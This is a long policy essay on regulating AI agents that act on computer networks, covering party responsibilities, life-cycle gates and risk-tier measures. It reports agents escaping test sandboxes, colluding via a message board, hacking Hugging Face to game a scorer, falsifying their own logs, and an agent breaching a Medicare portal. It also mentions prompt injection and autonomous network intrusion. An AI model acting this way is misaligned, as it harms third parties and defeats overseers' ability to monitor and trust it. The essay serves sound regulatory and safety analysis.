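# Regulating AI systems that can act on computer networks: life-cycle rules, risk tiers and the limits of existing law

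## What is an AI system that can act on a network, and what can a regulator take hold of?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with limited human involvement between steps. A chatbot returns text to its user, but an agent can also run commands, log in to online services, move files and change settings on other people's computers. Companies already use agents to answer customers, process invoices, screen job applications and write software. Proposals to regulate agents commonly impose duties at every stage from development to retirement, and sort agents into classes, with heavier duties for the more dangerous ones.

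*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven public and private frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of an AI agent. The EU AI Act, for example, covers agents only through its broad definition of an "AI system". There is more agreement about what agents do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, executes intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (such as by sending an email or altering a database), and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper identifies tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model.

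### The model and the system

The model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces text. The system is the model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it act. An agent is a system. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent runs on another company's model, EU regulators have two things to regulate, the model and the system around it, and often two companies with different legal duties.

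Osmond and Jego think that policymakers often confuse how advanced a model is with how much agency it has. They fault the G7's guiding principles for singling out the "most advanced" models, because a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model has a good deal once someone runs it in a loop with write access to a database.

An agent's action space is the set of actions it is technically able and permitted to take. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, sorts action spaces by reach. Some tools work only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they cannot affect any other system. Others reach the organisation's internal systems or external services run by third parties. Within each of these categories, an agent that can only read data is less dangerous than one that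 can also write it. "Computer use" agents have the widest action space. They operate a screen and browser much as a person would, so they don't need a purpose-built connection to each service. Much of an agent's reach depends on its permissions, which are the accounts, credentials and access rights that somebody has given it.

IMDA treats autonomy separately from an agent's tools. Two agents with the same tools differ in autonomy if one must follow a written procedure and the other works out its own. They also differ if a person approves every step one agent takes but only reviews the other's log afterwards.

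### One instruction, step by step

Suppose a developer at a retail company asks a coding agent to find out why the login page keeps timing out, fix it, and put the fix on the test server. The agent's software adds its maker's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and some of the project's files to the request. It sends all of this to the model, which may well run on the model provider's computers. The model returns a plan to reproduce the fault, read the login code, edit it, run the tests and copy the new version to the server.

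Next the model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. In this case it names the command line and the command that starts the tests. So far the model has produced only text, and the surrounding software does the rest. It reads the tool call, checks it against any limits somebody has set, may pause for the developer's approval, and then executes the command. Osmond and Jego make the same point about official warnings of "self-replicating" models: a model can write a script that copies files, but the files are copied only if a poorly isolated environment runs the script.

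The test server is a different machine, and the software needs a credential, such as a password or digital key, to log in. In the simplest set-up, it uses the one the developer has already stored. The server checks the credential and accepts the command. The credential doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the command, and the server logs the command under the developer's account. IMDA notes that current authentication systems typically assume one individual behind each identity and work poorly for agents that serve several people or start sub-agents. It advises giving every agent its own identity, tied to a person or department accountable for it, and never letting users grant an agent more access than they have themselves.

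The agent replaces the old files on the server with new ones and restarts the login service. The database refuses the connection, and the agent receives an error message. The agent's software adds the message to the model's earlier input, and the model produces the next step. For Osmond and Jego, this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing is the structural difference between an agent and a model that answers once.

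Trouble can begin on the second round, if the agent is searching for the cause of the refusal and finds a settings file that contains the database administrator's password. The developer said nothing about the database, but the password would probably let the agent complete the task. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. Here the developer chose the goal, but if the agent uses the administrator's account to reach it, no person will have chosen that method.

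A regulator can take hold of two things, the abilities of the model and the permissions of the system, and controlling only one leaves a gap. Osmond and Jego would blame the people who set up the access. In their view, the prompt and tools strictly limit what an agent can do, so an agent that reaches too much data is evidence that its developer failed to install proper controls. The access setup is a sensible place to look first, but their claim is too strong, because a model can fail to follow its prompt and an agent may be able to defeat a technical barrier. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

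### Who controls what

Five parties are involved in the coding agent's work. One company may fill several of these roles, for example when it downloads a freely available model and builds its own agent on it.

| Party | What it controls | Where a rule could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, the requests the model refuses, access to the model; also monitoring and cut-off, if the model runs on its computers | Tests for dangerous abilities before release; limits on who gets access |
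| System provider | The loop, the tools on offer, default limits, approval requests, logs | Safe defaults; a working way to stop the agent; a record of every tool call |
| Deployer (the retail company) | The accounts, data and machines within the agent's reach; supervision | Minimum access; monitoring; cancellation of credentials at retirement |
| Tool or platform owner | Log-in checks, the scope and lifetime of keys, limits on requests | Narrow keys; separate identities for agents |
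| User (the developer) | The goal, extra instructions, the answer to approval requests | Training; approval before irreversible steps |

Reed and colleagues add the recipient, the person or organisation that is affected by the agent's action but had no part in producing it. If the coding agent damaged a stranger's server, the stranger would be the recipient.

Any of the five could have kept the agent from using the administrator's password. The model provider could have trained the model to stop and ask when it finds an unfamiliar credential, and the system provider could have built its software to require approval at that point. The retail company could have kept the password out of the file. Whoever runs the database could have restricted the administrator's account to certain machines, and the developer could have put the database off limits in the request. This is the many-hands problem,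 the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several parties each control part of an agent.

The parties also know different things. Reed and colleagues describe model developers who know the failure modes but not the eventual uses, and users who know their own use but may never hear of the failure modes. Some risks can't be assigned to a single party because they arise only when the components interact. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) therefore conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that risk management for agents must continue during use, since the model provider cannot fully anticipate what will happen once somebody connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. A duty on one party will often achieve little unless another party has a duty to pass on what it knows.

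The user's approval is also not enough on its own. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale, and that people who approve many requests tire of the alerts and come to over-trust a system that has behaved well so far.

### Rules before harm, liability after it

Some rules apply whether or not anybody has suffered harm, such as a requirement that a provider test its model or that a company keep logs. Liability rules determine who must pay for damage that has already happened. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine is not absolute, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took. When an AI agent finds its own route to a goal, that route is hard to foresee, so a company may escape liability because nobody could have predicted it. A prior duty to test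 would make this less likely, since a provider that was required to look for a fault cannot easily claim that it did not know about it.

A handful of terms recur in the laws and proposals:

- **Provider and deployer.** The provider builds a model or system and supplies it, and the deployer puts it to use. Usage varies: Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for a company in the middle of the chain that adapts a model for a specific purpose.
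- **Life-cycle regulation** attaches duties to development, release, operation and retirement, where a simple licence or a single safety check would attach them to one moment only.
- **Risk tier** means a legal or proposed class of systems that carries its own set of duties. Lawmakers can define a tier by what a system is for, by what it has permission to do, or by how capable its model is.
- **Capability threshold** means a level of tested ability, for example in finding and exploiting software flaws, that triggers extra duties.
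- **Authorisation** is permission to use a computer system, and most hacking law turns on it. It differs from technical access. The administrator's password would open the database, but that does not show that anyone with the right to decide had agreed to the agent's using it.

### Three agents

Three hypothetical agents make it possible to compare the regimes. All three could run on the same model.

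| | Tools | Permissions | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Office assistant** | Email, calendar, a travel-booking service | One employee's mailbox and calendar; a company card with a spending limit | The employee approves purchases above the limit; other steps run unattended |
| **Coding agent** | Command line, code repository, package installer, open internet | The developer's repository account and a key to the test server | The developer approves releases to customers and can read the log |
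| **Penetration-testing agent** | Command line, network scanners, software for exploiting flaws and cracking passwords | At the start, one ordinary employee account on the client's network; a contract lists the machines it may attack, and the dates | A security specialist watches and can halt it |

The office assistant has the narrowest tools, but it reads messages from strangers. An attacker can try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email in the hope that the model will follow them. The assistant's mistakes can also be hard to undo, because there is no reliable way to recall a sent email.

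The coding agent can take far more actions than its job description suggests. A command line with internet access can run almost any program, including those the penetration-testing agent uses. The coding agent is kept to ordinary software work mostly by its instructions, its credentials and its model's training.

A security firm operates the penetration-testing agent for a client that wants to find the weaknesses in its own network before a criminal does. The agent is meant to break in and acquire passwords and access rights that nobody gave it, so its permissions grow as it works. The test is lawful only on the machines listed in the contract, and one wrong address makes it a crime.

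### What such agents could do in late 2026

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The earlier benchmark was a small, weakly defended company network, which a model first completed in the spring. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

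The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is better evidence of what a penetration-testing agent can do with its safeguards off than of what a member of the public could do with the released product.

The usual measure of an agent's ability at general work is its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's latest tests of public models and finds that their abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's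 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially now that the tests include much longer tasks. The models' judgment lags behind these abilities. In the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

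Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes how well such figures apply to real work. Naam compared METR-style horizons, estimated from benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap matters a great deal for the coding agent, which often handles vague requests and half-documented systems. It matters less for the penetration-testing agent's main task, because an attempt to break into a network has a checkable result. Whether a newly discovered machine belongs to the client is less clear-cut, so the agent's weaker judgment matters more there.

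## Why regulate every stage, and what would each stage require?

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. On 8 July some of the agents got out, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which nobody at OpenAI had told them to do.

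Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, an alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI's staff to investigate. On 20 July they found evidence that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

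### Three accounts of one attack

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

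According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company added that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to the test. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. They read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

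The three organisations disagree about the motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR found that they could already produce a correct answer to any task before the attack began. The agents expected an automated scorer to check whether they had reached the answer by the intended route, though OpenAI's scorer did not check this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the search for solutions was a primary driver, and that worry about the scorer kept agents going for days after they had the answers. METR's account of the attack is more reliable because it had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from a record of actions.

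The transcripts contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". METR quotes agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, and OpenAI quotes others that called it unethical and refused.

METR's investigation had its own limits. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents under test.

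OpenAI had warnings before the escape. Its technical report says that agents in training had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an earlier run of the same cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the escape.

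A second case came to light in September. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied public and non-public files. Drawing on documents tabled in parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September. It sent the notice to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it until the following afternoon. When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, investigators had found no evidence of access to personal information (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Albanese ordered an urgent review, and the government plans AI safety legislation for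 2027.

### Too late at the point of sale

Much product law requires the maker to show that a product is safe before putting it on the market, but regulates little of what happens during development. This works well for a toaster, because a toaster being tested can hurt only the people in the room.

A rule triggered by sale would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. (GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public product, played a smaller part.) The Medicare agent was also internal. According to The Next Web, Europe has the same gap, because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to the most capable models only once they are on the market.

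A check before release can also fail when an agent genuinely passes it and then changes. Suppose the office assistant from the previous section does well in every test in March. In May the model provider replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and in June the employee connects the assistant to the company's payment system. In July it reads a malicious email and saves part of it to its long-term memory, so the text reappears in later sessions. By August the March test results no longer describe the assistant in use. This is behavioural drift, a change in an agent's behaviour after release caused by its memory, new tools, updates or surroundings.

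In its investigation after the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. This is an encouraging sign for the product's safeguards, but it also means that a test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. A regulator can't assume the result still holds when one of them changes.

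### A life cycle with gates

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed recent proposal for agents. Its Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle (TADL) divides an agent's life into six phases. Each phase ends at a gate, a list of conditions the agent must meet before work moves on. An agent that fails goes back to the previous phase.

| Phase | Main evidence | Conditions for moving on |
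|---|---|---|
| Specification | Risk assessment; threat model; a record of whose instructions and interests count | Risk tier confirmed; applicable law identified; threat model reviewed |
| Design | Table of tool permissions; memory policy; oversight plan; privacy assessment | Safety and privacy reviews passed; permissions and oversight plan approved |
| Training and fine-tuning | Record of data sources; description of the alignment training; safety results | Good behaviour in scenarios held back from training; robustness thresholds met |
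| Evaluation | Report from testers who play the attacker; benchmark results; register of remaining risks | No unresolved critical failure; a responsible party has accepted the remaining risks |
| Deployment | Limits on capabilities; monitoring set-up; incident-response plan | Trial runs passed; monitoring active; a way to roll back |
| Monitoring | Incident logs; periodic test reports; records of tests after changes | Incident rate below a set threshold; tests completed on schedule and after changes |

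Syed and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an agent that drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In the design phase, the agent gets read-only access to patient data and may write only to drafts. Testers then give it ambiguous conversations, rare conditions and attempts to extract private information. At first, a physician reviews every note. Later, the hospital samples notes for accuracy and treats heavy editing by physicians as a sign of a problem.

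TADL requires more evidence as risk rises, using four tiers defined by the likely consequences of failure. The lowest tier allows a light self-assessment, while the highest, critical, requires formal safety analysis, independent attack testing and a person who can step in before harm becomes irreversible. Of the three example agents, the office assistant would be in the moderate tier, which includes scheduling, and the coding agent in the high tier, which includes code deployment. The penetration-testing agent matches none of the listed examples, but it would probably be high-tier for a client such as a retailer and critical for a hospital or a power company.

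Nobody has tried TADL on a working product. Syed and colleagues describe it as a conceptual framework whose gates still need testing, so it shows what a life-cycle rule could contain but doesn't provide evidence that such a rule would reduce harm.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is similarly divided into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Its thirteen principles, most of which UKAuthority lists, include securing infrastructure, documenting data and models, testing, and monitoring how the system behaves. ETSI, a European standards body, built on the code in the European standard EN 304 223, published in December 2025. The standard keeps the five phases and also has thirteen principles, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*.

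The code and the standard cover AI systems in general, but they mainly aim to protect an AI system and its owner from attackers. In July, an AI system endangered outsiders instead. Some of the same measures would help in both cases, since a well-isolated test environment is hard to break into and out of. But a company could read the code as giving it duties only to itself and its customers, and not to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was affected by an experiment it had no part in. The code is also not designed for academics who build and test AI systems only for research, with no plan to deploy them, and iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) shows the same wording in the European standard. This exemption would not have covered OpenAI, which isn't a university. But it now looks less safe, because it assumes that an undeployed system is of little concern to outsiders,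 and that assumption failed in July.

### Development and internal testing

At this stage the duties fall on whoever trains the model and whoever builds the system around it. Before training starts, TADL requires them to write down what the agent is for, what could go wrong and which tools it may use. They must then show that the agent behaves well in situations that were not part of its training.

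TADL doesn't require active monitoring and an incident-response plan until the deployment gate, after evaluation is over. But the attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, and the first unauthorised internet access happened during training. The oversight plan from the design phase might fill some of this gap, but a rule modelled on TADL should bring the later conditions forward, so that an agent with a command line is contained and monitored from the first time anybody runs it.

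OpenAI's own new rules are more specific about testing. Whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluation, automated checks must monitor its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons. For the most severe alerts, responding staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

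The stopping rule may matter more than the monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. The alert of 27 June reached the staff on call, who investigated and let the run continue. That response would have satisfied a law that required only monitoring. A more useful rule would make stopping the default, specify who can overrule it and require a written reason before a restart. An inspector could then review the alert, the decision and the reason as evidence.

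Providers could also lower the risk, at fairly little expense, by removing broken tasks and rewarding agents that report a task as impossible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and some of those tasks may have no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI's technical report also traces the earliest trouble in May to training tasks that were impossible because the agent could not reach the files it needed. Some agents that exploited their environment in training had been rewarded for it, according to The Next Web.

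### Release

Before release, TADL requires a report from testers who have attacked the agent, results measured against set thresholds and a register of the risks that remain. An unresolved critical failure stops the release. The system provider does most of this work, and the deployer then sets the agent's limits, turns on monitoring and introduces the agent in steps.

This gate depends heavily on somebody's judgment, as prompt injection shows. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark with 1,054 test cases in which such attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about one time in four. GPT-4 is an old model, but they still class a defence with formal guarantees as an unsolved problem. If a successful injection always counted as a critical failure, no assistant that reads email from strangers could go on sale. In practice the provider will record the risk, reduce it and find a responsible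 party to accept it, and that party may well be an executive under pressure to launch on time. TADL requires independent attack testing only in its highest tier, so the company would largely assess its own product in the case of the office assistant and the coding agent.

Safeguards at release can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines, though it did not conclude that such filters were a mistake. Its experience suggests that release rules that restrict cybersecurity abilities should include a quick way for victims of an attack to get access.

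### Operation

Once an agent is running, most duties pass to the deployer, who can see what it is doing. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity agency, published guidance on agents on 24 July. It advises organisations to set explicit limits on what an agent may plan and execute alone, log its actions and their outcomes, and have a way to interrupt it (ASD, 2026). It also suggests live monitoring and alerts for unauthorised behaviour.

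Syed and colleagues would base the time limit for human intervention on the fastest credible route to harm rather than fix a single figure. An agent controlling machinery might need an override within moments, while a note-drafting agent can wait until a doctor signs the note. This seems right, though it makes the duty harder to enforce. For the penetration-testing agent, the fastest route to harm is one command sent to the wrong address. No human observer could catch that in time, so a technical block on every address outside the contract would give better protection than a specialist watching a screen.

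Logs are useful only if the agent cannot edit them. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify or delete records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. A logging rule should therefore require storage outside the agent's reach. Syed and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted standard for agent audit logs, so the rule would also need to specify a format to prevent each company from recording whatever suits it.

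The other half of the proposals for this stage concerns incident reporting, and OpenAI's two cases show why the details matter. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the attack. It did not notify Australia until at least 29 days after it had recorded the Medicare breach, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the notification email arrived. A reporting rule needs to set a deadline, provide a contact address with someone on call, and specify when the reporting period begins. If the period begins when a company discovers a breach, a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report. In the Medicare case, discovery took almost two months.

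The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and actions against users' wishes. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would get broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and examine training data. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has called for a legal duty to publish agent traces, the records of what engineers asked and what the agents did.

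Full publication would go too far in many cases, since a trace of a successful break-in can contain live passwords and show how to repeat it. Giving investigators confidential access would avoid most of that danger. METR says in a footnote that its researchers knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back, which is a good reason to make access compulsory.

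### Updates

TADL requires a new evaluation after a change to the model, the tools or the relevant policies, or after a significant change to the agent's environment. The company records each test and what prompted it.

The duty to test is hard to carry out unless companies must also tell each other about changes. A small firm that builds an office assistant on a hosted model may not know that the provider has altered the model, and the provider does not know that the firm has just added a payments tool. Each would have to notify the other, or at least whichever is further down the chain, before anyone could tell that earlier test results no longer applied.

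Some agents change too often for full re-testing. The coding agent, for example, routinely installs new software packages, each of which alters its environment. A workable rule would reserve the full evaluation for changes that widen what the agent can do, such as a new model, a new credential or a tool that can write where the old one could only read, and leave the rest to automatic tests. An update may also be urgent because it closes a security hole that attackers already know about. TADL requires that tests be complete after a triggering change, but doesn't specify whether the changed agent may keep working in the meantime. It should usually be allowed to do so after a security fix, but not after receiving a new set of permissions.

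### Retirement

TADL has no retirement phase; its last phase leads back to the first. The British code does better because the UK government, after a public call for evidence, added a principle on the end of a system's life. This principle covers transferring a model or its training data to a new owner and retiring models and systems.

When an agent is retired, the most urgent task is revoking its access. Switching off the software leaves its accounts, keys, stored memory and scheduled tasks in place. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents used credentials that others had left exposed on the internet. An intruder could use a forgotten key to a retired agent's server in the same way.

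The deployer is the natural party to do this, since it granted the access. The table of tool permissions from TADL's design phase could serve as a checklist if it has been kept up to date, and the evidence would be a dated record that each credential has been cancelled. Because there is no later stage to delay if the check is incomplete, the deployer would remain responsible for the agent until it had completed the list. A model provider can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) of the prototype behind the attack. A provider can no longer do this once it has published the weights for anyone to download.

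### Should the law leave development alone?

Many people who accept rules for how companies use AI object to rules for how they develop it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining only its motor. On this view, safety depends on the application, so lawmakers should regulate applications and not the general technology. Rules on the technology would burden research and open-source work and make developers answer for uses they could not foresee or prevent.

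The argument has force because the same model could run all three example agents, and what makes one of them dangerous is largely its tools and permissions. Osmond and Jego object to rules aimed at the "most advanced" models for the same reason. A supporter of Ng's view could add that laws against hacking already apply to laboratories, and that OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid both the embarrassment and the lawsuit that California has since brought.

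But Ng's distinction assumes that development comes before use, and for agents the two overlap. A developer trains an agent by letting it act, with a command line and sometimes a connection to the internet, and rewarding what works. Unlike a motor on a test bench, an agent in training can log in to another company's servers. By late May, OpenAI's agents in training were already using other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face. For the owner of the server, this kind of training amounts to use of the system.

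The incident gives a strong reason to require containment, monitoring and reporting whenever somebody runs a capable agent on a machine from which it might reach other people's machines, whether for a customer or for an experiment. This is a narrower rule than some advocates of development controls would like, because the incident gives no reason to license the training of a model on text or to regulate research that never lets a model act on anything. A defender of use-based regulation could accept these requirements by counting an internal test as a use. The remaining disagreement would be about thresholds, and about whether a regulator or only the company should judge the containment before a test begins.

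Commercial incentives alone did not produce adequate containment in this case. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitoring before July and ran it on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations. It had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. This is a sensible way to measure them, but it means that a model's most dangerous configuration may exist inside the laboratory, where rules triggered by release have the least effect.

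### The cost to small developers

Every gate costs money, and a large company can spread the cost over more customers. TADL's six phases require around two dozen kinds of document and record. A three-person firm selling an office assistant could need more time to prepare these than to write the software.

Computing time for routine tests costs less than staff and investigations, as the low cost of the attempts on the Zero Energy network suggests. METR estimates that its researchers used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to study about a week of activity. No small developer could pay for an investigation on that scale, so a law that required one after a serious incident would also have to specify who pays for it.

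A few features of the proposals would reduce the compliance work. TADL allows self-assessment in its lowest tier. The UK government published an implementation guide aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. Dividing the work according to what each firm controls would probably help most. A firm that builds on somebody else's model can't document how that model was trained, so it should be able to rely on the model provider's evidence and test only the tools, permissions and instructions it has added.

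Exempting companies just because they are small would be a mistake. OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a firm of three people could then run an agent capable of a similar attack. Containment duties should depend on what the agent can do and reach. A small firm whose assistant can only read a calendar would have little to prove. If the same firm gives an agent a command line, an open internet connection and a model that can break into networks, the firm's size does not reduce the risk to other people's servers.

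## By what measure could agents be sorted into tiers?

A law that puts heavier duties on more dangerous agents needs a way to rank them. The main candidates are the computing power behind the model, the purpose the provider declares, the model's ability in tests, the agent's autonomy, and its actions and permissions. The choice matters because the same agent can be in the top tier by one measure and the bottom by another.

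### Training compute

Developers count training compute in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. An outsider can estimate the figure with a rule of thumb from *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), which multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's trained numbers) and the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Compute is also fairly easy to detect and restrict, partly because so few companies make the chips, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

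However, a developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it reviewed imposes duties based on inference compute, the computing a model uses while it runs. It estimates that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training FLOPs in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOPs, so the second model could have the same capability as the first and still fall below it.

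*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* would therefore combine training and inference compute in a weighted sum of their logarithms. Osogami doubts that this would work for agents. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference than with training, and several operators can run the same agent in parallel. An agent can also store the results of one run for use in another, which makes it unclear where a run ends. If the agent keeps learning as it runs, inference and training are no longer separate.

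Training compute is useful as an easy first filter for deciding which models need closer testing. But even a perfect count of that compute would not separate the three example agents, because all of them could run on one model.

### Purpose and social role

The EU's high-risk class largely depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider states for it. The same mistake does more harm in a hospital than in a shoe shop, so the purpose gives information about consequences that nobody could find in the software itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accordingly ranks systems for fields such as critical infrastructure, defence and biological design above equally capable general-purpose ones.

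An agent's purpose is a poor guide to what it can reach, though. The coding agent and the penetration-testing agent have very different purposes, yet both have a command line. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had the harmless purpose of researching medical spending.

Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, object that people also find their own uses for a product. A cleaning robot can become an elderly person's main companion without any technical change. Ning and Ding would classify systems by their actual integration into four settings, which they call cyber, physical, social and thinking. An assessor grades each one as minimal, moderate or deep. "Cyber" covers data, memory and decisions without human oversight, and "thinking" covers planning and setting goals. The pattern of grades determines the tier:

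- Confined Actors have moderate or deep integration in one or two settings and a minimal social role. Their makers face stricter product liability and safety certification.
- Socially-Aware Interactors have at least moderate integration in three settings, including the social one. Their makers and deployers owe duties of care to the people who come to rely on them, and the systems get limited rights, such as protection against arbitrary deactivation.
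- CPST-Integrated Agents are deeply integrated in all four settings. They would have a restricted legal personhood, similar to that of a company.

Makers would assess their own products, accredited auditors would check the results, and a regulator would settle disputes. A new assessment would follow a major update, a year or so of use, or reports that people's relationships with the system had changed.

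This produces odd results for agents on computer networks. Ning and Ding state that a system with high cyber and thinking scores can remain a Confined Actor if it lacks the physical and social dimensions. The penetration-testing agent would therefore be in the lowest tier, whatever it could break into. Even a limited protection against arbitrary deactivation could also give a company grounds to dispute a shutdown while a misbehaving agent was still running. Ning and Ding designed the scheme mainly for companion robots, tutors and similar systems, and acknowledge that systems that don't deal with people may need different definitions.

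### Tested ability

A regulator can also look at what the model does in tests. Test results are much better evidence of the danger of a break-in than compute or purpose. The Zero Energy results, for example, show directly that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a defended network. Some developers and the US government already use capability thresholds.

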